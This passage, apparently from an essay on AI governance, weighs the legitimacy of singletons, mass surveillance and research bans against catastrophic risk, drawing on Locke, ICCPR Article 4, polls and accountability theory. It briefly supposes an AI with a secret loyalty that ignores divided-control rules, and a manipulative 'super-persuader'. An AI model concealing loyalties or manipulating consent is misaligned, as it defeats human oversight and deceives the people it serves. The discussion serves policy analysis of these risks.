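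The comparison also depends on whether people could recover. Extinction is final, while a pandemic that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 and permanent tyranny a loss of 50. A measure that reduces the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points is then worthwhile if it adds less than 10 points to the risk of permanent tyranny. If it instead reduces the risk of a recoverable disaster with a loss of 10 by the same amount, the limit is 1 point. Caplan raises the possibility that endless totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. If it would be, both limits should be lower.

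### Which safeguards help?

Divided control works best against a leader who tries to take over a system that other people helped to build. Automated soldiers could require orders from several independent bodies, much as several parties could hold the keys to surveillance footage. Such rules would not stop an AI with a secret loyalty, which might ignore them. To prevent secret loyalties, developers would have to let people who distrust one another inspect the system and its training.

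Giving an institution narrow powers limits what a usurper would gain by seizing it. Someone who took over an agency that inspects AI chips could favor some developers over others, but could not easily find and arrest dissidents. However, powers tend to grow. Caplan's example is a world environmental agency, which would end up running much of each country's domestic policy if it were strong enough to succeed.

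Internal diversity helps against the slower danger that a whole government turns bad and nobody can imagine anything better. Countries that keep their own laws, press and police give people something to compare their government with and somewhere else to go. If these countries also keep their own armed forces, they can resist a takeover, but they can also resist the authority when it tries to prevent a catastrophe. Keeping people in essential government and military jobs has a similar drawback, because people who can refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse a justified emergency order.

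Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability could even protect against tyranny. AI systems could enforce a treaty or constitution that prevented anyone from abolishing elections, while leaving voters free to change almost everything else. This would make good institutions harder to overthrow, but the founders would have to get the permanent rules right, because the same systems would enforce their mistakes.

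## Who has the right to impose such measures

Safeguards can limit what an emergency authority does with its power, but they do not give it a right to that power. Suppose a superpower secretly monitors every biology laboratory on Earth and stops an attack that would have killed a billion people. Almost everyone benefits, but that does not by itself make the monitoring legitimate, and the people who were spied on could still ask who put the superpower in charge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that whoever knows best is entitled to rule.

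Legitimacy has two senses. An authority is legitimate in fact if people accept it, and legitimate by right if it is entitled to govern. A popular government that persecutes a minority may be legitimate only in fact, while a court that protects the minority against the majority's wishes may be legitimate only by right.

Public acceptance helps stabilization because people who accept inspectors let them in and report suspicious purchases. Bostrom expects that some people would see a global institution as less legitimate than a national government. Acceptance alone cannot establish a right to impose such measures, however, because propaganda can also produce it.

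Bostrom mostly leaves aside the question of who has the right to impose such measures. He writes that the capacity to stabilize a vulnerable world need not mean the ability to do so "using only fully legitimate means". A dominant superpower would therefore meet his requirement in theory, though he does not recommend one.

He does limit his argument to the power to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. This limit helps less than it might seem to, because people can agree to a prohibition without agreeing to every way of enforcing it. Most people want burglary to be illegal, but few would accept a police camera in their bedroom to prevent it.

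### The argument from necessity

John Locke believed that legitimate government rests on consent. But in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he also allowed rulers what he called prerogative, the power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". Legislatures can be too slow, and they can't foresee everything. If a house is on fire, for example, officials may have to pull down an innocent neighbor's house to stop the fire from spreading.

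If a discovery gave governments only hours to respond and officials had no legal power to seize a laboratory's equipment, Locke's argument would support seizing it anyway.

Locke also saw that when people let a good ruler use prerogative freely, a worse successor can claim the same powers as a right. He thought no judge on Earth could settle a dispute between the people and their ruler over whether an action served the public good, and that the people's last resort was to resist. A singleton would remove that last resort, since by definition it can defeat any internal threat.

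Modern law relies less on the ruler's judgment. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets a state suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, and it must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It may not suspend certain rights even in an emergency, and it must tell the covenant's other parties which rights it has suspended and why.

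| Right | Can a state suspend it? | What this could mean for stabilization |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes | Cameras in homes could be lawful for a time |
| Free movement | Yes | Police could seal off a region |
| Free expression | Yes | A government could ban publication of a discovery |
| Liberty | Partly | Police could detain suspects, but courts must still be able to review each detention |
| Life | No | Police could not execute people for owning banned materials |
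| Freedom from torture | No | Police could not torture a plotter to find accomplices |
| Freedom from retroactive punishment | No | Courts could not jail scientists for research that was legal at the time |
| Freedom of thought | No | Officials could not force people to give up apocalyptic beliefs |

In Bostrom's optimistic version of "easy nukes", punishments for having banned materials might include execution on the spot, which Article 4 would not permit even in such a crisis. But states may suspend the right to privacy, which is the main right that the High-tech Panopticon would sacrifice. The main legal protection against the Panopticon is therefore the requirement of strict necessity.

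That protection is also incomplete because China, one of the two states that would lead MIRI's proposed halt, has not ratified the covenant, as Bostrom and colleagues note. Some rules, including the bans on slavery, torture and genocide, bind every state whether or not it has signed a treaty, but lawyers do not usually count privacy among them.

### Emergencies that have not happened yet

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is suited to dangers that have already arrived, but conditional stabilization may require action earlier. The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in 1984 to interpret the covenant, require an actual or imminent danger. Under them, a government may not suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The principles are not a treaty, but they are an influential guide to the covenant.

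But a monitoring system takes years to build, so governments might have to start while the danger is still only potential. If starting meant suspending rights, a government that strictly followed the principles would begin too late.

One could stretch "imminent" to mean that the last chance to act is near. This reading makes sense for a system that takes years to build, but any government that wanted more power could claim that its last chance had come. The strict rule exists because governments have often declared emergencies over vague threats.

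It is safer to separate preparing a measure from using it. A legislature can register AI chips, license companies that make DNA and train inspectors under ordinary laws, without emergency powers. The strict rule then applies only when somebody wants to go further. This works less well for the Panopticon, because making everyone wear a tag would intrude on their privacy even before anyone watched the feed.

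Emergency rules also assume that the emergency will end. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. As Rost recounts, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Bostrom points out that if no protective technology is possible, the world could become permanently vulnerable. A government that suspended privacy for as long as that danger lasted would in effect have abolished privacy. It would have to justify a permanent constitutional change, which is much harder to do on grounds of necessity alone.

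Article 4 also gives a state no authority over other countries, so the United States could not declare an emergency on behalf of Brazil. The UN Charter permits force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Any permanent member can veto that approval, and the veto was also at issue in the Baruch Plan. A strike on a data center in a country that had attacked nobody would be hard to justify under either rule. States could agree to such measures by treaty, but the treaty would not bind countries that did not join.

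### Consent in both directions

Almost nobody has agreed to wear a freedom tag or obey a world authority. Locke argued that people who live in a country and enjoy its protection tacitly consent to its laws. That argument is more convincing if they are free to leave. Under a singleton they would have nowhere to go, so staying would not show that they had consented.

But people have not agreed to the present course either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk. They conclude that fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits if things go well.

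They generalize this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where full compensation afterward is impossible, for instance because the victim is dead. By the same reasoning, a government that monitored or detained innocent people for the sake of stabilization would owe them something too. But compensation does not replace consent. A surgeon who operated on a stranger without asking would have done wrong even if the operation succeeded and the surgeon paid the patient generously.

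In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord argues that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence. Even a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks anyone who imposes such a risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. In his view, neither Silicon Valley nor the West should make the decision before most of the world has seriously considered it.

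If everyone could veto both the risks and the restrictions that others impose on them, neither building superintelligence nor banning it would be permissible, since eight billion people will never all agree. But imposing a risk is not quite the same as restricting someone who imposes one. If a tenant stores explosives in the cellar of an apartment building, the neighbors may remove them without the tenant's consent, because the tenant is endangering the neighbors without theirs. This does not give the neighbors a right to search every apartment every night.

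The argument from imposed risk therefore supports restrictions on AI developers much more strongly than it supports surveillance of everyone. It could support wider searches if any tenant might have a bomb and nobody could tell which, as in "easy nukes". Even then, the neighbors would need good evidence that the danger was real.

A halt to AI development also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who would accept a large risk for a chance at a cure. Many people think delaying a possible cure is less serious than exposing someone to a risk of death, though this view is harder to defend the longer the halt lasts.

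### Public opinion on bans

Polls can show whether people would regard a measure as legitimate, though they cannot establish consent. Recent American polls find broad support for slowing AI development, though support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative.

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what US companies should do. The polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). In the poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which had a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, likely voters had to choose between paired policies.

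| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options on the pace of AI development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
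| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

Voters preferred a ban to no rules by more than three to one, but preferred safety standards to a ban by about the same margin. The 68 percent figure is therefore good evidence that most voters do not want AI left unregulated, and weaker evidence that they prefer a ban to other kinds of regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

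Opposition to superintelligence in particular may be stronger. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reported that most of the 2,000 adults surveyed did not support developing even human-level AI until it could be proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

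Competition with China does not seem to change many minds. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters chose caution over staying ahead of countries like China.

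The Fox poll found little agreement about who should regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans may therefore accept limits on AI without accepting any particular authority's right to impose them.

Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population, and they cannot consent for the girl in Azerbaijan. The bill partly reflects this. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Supporting the bill also does not mean agreeing to a world government or to wearing a camera around the neck.

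### How persuasive AI could hollow out consent

Even a worldwide vote might do little to justify such measures if AI could talk people into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could get almost any person or group to accept almost any position or deal. If one existed, they argue, consent could no longer be the main thing that makes a transaction acceptable.

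A much less persuasive system could still decide a close vote. Suppose 45 percent of people support a permanent world authority and 55 percent oppose it. A system that persuaded one in ten opponents would raise support to 50.5 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. This would help protect people from an outside manipulator. But if the authority seeking consent also chose the guardians, it could approve its own powers. People would need advisers from several independent sources, which a singleton might not allow.

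The same paper also warns that if digital minds won the right to vote, someone could copy those whose opinions suited them until the copies outnumbered all other voters. These dangers are a reason to seek agreement on emergency powers before such systems exist, although an early vote would bind people who were too young to take part.

### Accountability without comparable minds

Consent given once would not be enough if people could never hold the authority to account. Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To hold an authority to account, people must be able to see what it does, make it justify its decisions, and punish it for bad ones. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can check inflation figures, question its officials with help from their own economists, and replace its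 leaders.

Rost expects all three checks on a superintelligent authority to fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the authority's performance. Suppose each check has a 30 percent chance of missing an abuse. All three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but 30 percent of the time if they always failed together.

Publishing a superintelligence's reasoning might not solve this, because the reasoning might be beyond anyone's understanding even with full access. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, presented a different problem. Its developer kept the method secret, but experts could have understood it if they had seen it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS but required warnings about its limitations.

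People could instead judge an authority by its results, as the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority would allow. But results are very weak evidence of whether an authority prevents rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year without any authority, the world would still have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years. A decade without catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely under a useless authority as under an excellent one. The same problem would affect an authority run by humans.

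Rost's argument weakens the case for Torres's "supersingleton" far more than the case for a human agency that uses weaker AI. People may be able to oversee a mind unlike their own by using other AI systems, much as legislators rely on economists. Rost acknowledges that several superintelligent systems could check one another, which might change parts of the analysis. But people would then have to trust AI advisers whose work they could not check either. Rost also notes that if people had no effective way to contest the system's decisions, the philosopher Philip Pettit would call its rule domination even if it governed well.

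### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a stabilizing measure. It should be necessary, meaning nothing milder would work. It should be proportionate, doing no more harm than the danger justifies. The people it affects should consent to it, be able to hold those in charge to account, and be able to reverse it.

| Test | Singleton | Worldwide surveillance | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
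| Necessity | Only if states will not cooperate and a narrower authority would fail | Only if lone plotters could cause a catastrophe with common materials | Only if defenses are not ready and delay would help |
| Proportionality | Weak: it would control taxes and territory even if only one technology were dangerous | Weak: if one person in a million is a plotter, it watches a million people to find each one | Stronger for a few materials or chips, weaker for a whole field of science |
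| Consent | Possible by treaty, absent if one power imposes it | Very weak, since nobody could opt out | Possible for a public ban, but people cannot approve a secret they do not know about |
| Accountability | Elections and courts could help, but no outside power could enforce their decisions | Audits and divided keys could help unless the keyholders collude | Good for chips that inspectors can count, poor for secret knowledge |
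| Reversibility | Weakest, because of the risk of lock-in | Uncertain, because critics under surveillance may be unable to organize | Strongest, since people can publish or resume research later |

Suppression does best overall, but mainly when governments apply it openly to physical things. Even open suppression is not fully reversible, because people who die waiting for a suppressed medicine will not benefit when the ban ends.

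The case for surveilling everyone is strongest when a weapon is so easy to make that no milder measure would work. A government could then meet the tests of necessity and proportionality while having very little consent. If the crisis left no time to ask people, accountability and reversibility would become more important, because they give people a chance to reject the surveillance afterward. An independent court and a short time limit would provide some of that chance, but only if the court had the power to make officials switch the system off.

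A singleton formed by treaty could start with considerable consent, but later generations might be unable to withdraw it. If one superpower imposed the singleton, people would not have agreed to it and would have no reliable way to end it. It might still save their lives, but necessity could at most justify the rescue. The superpower would need another justification to keep ruling them afterward.
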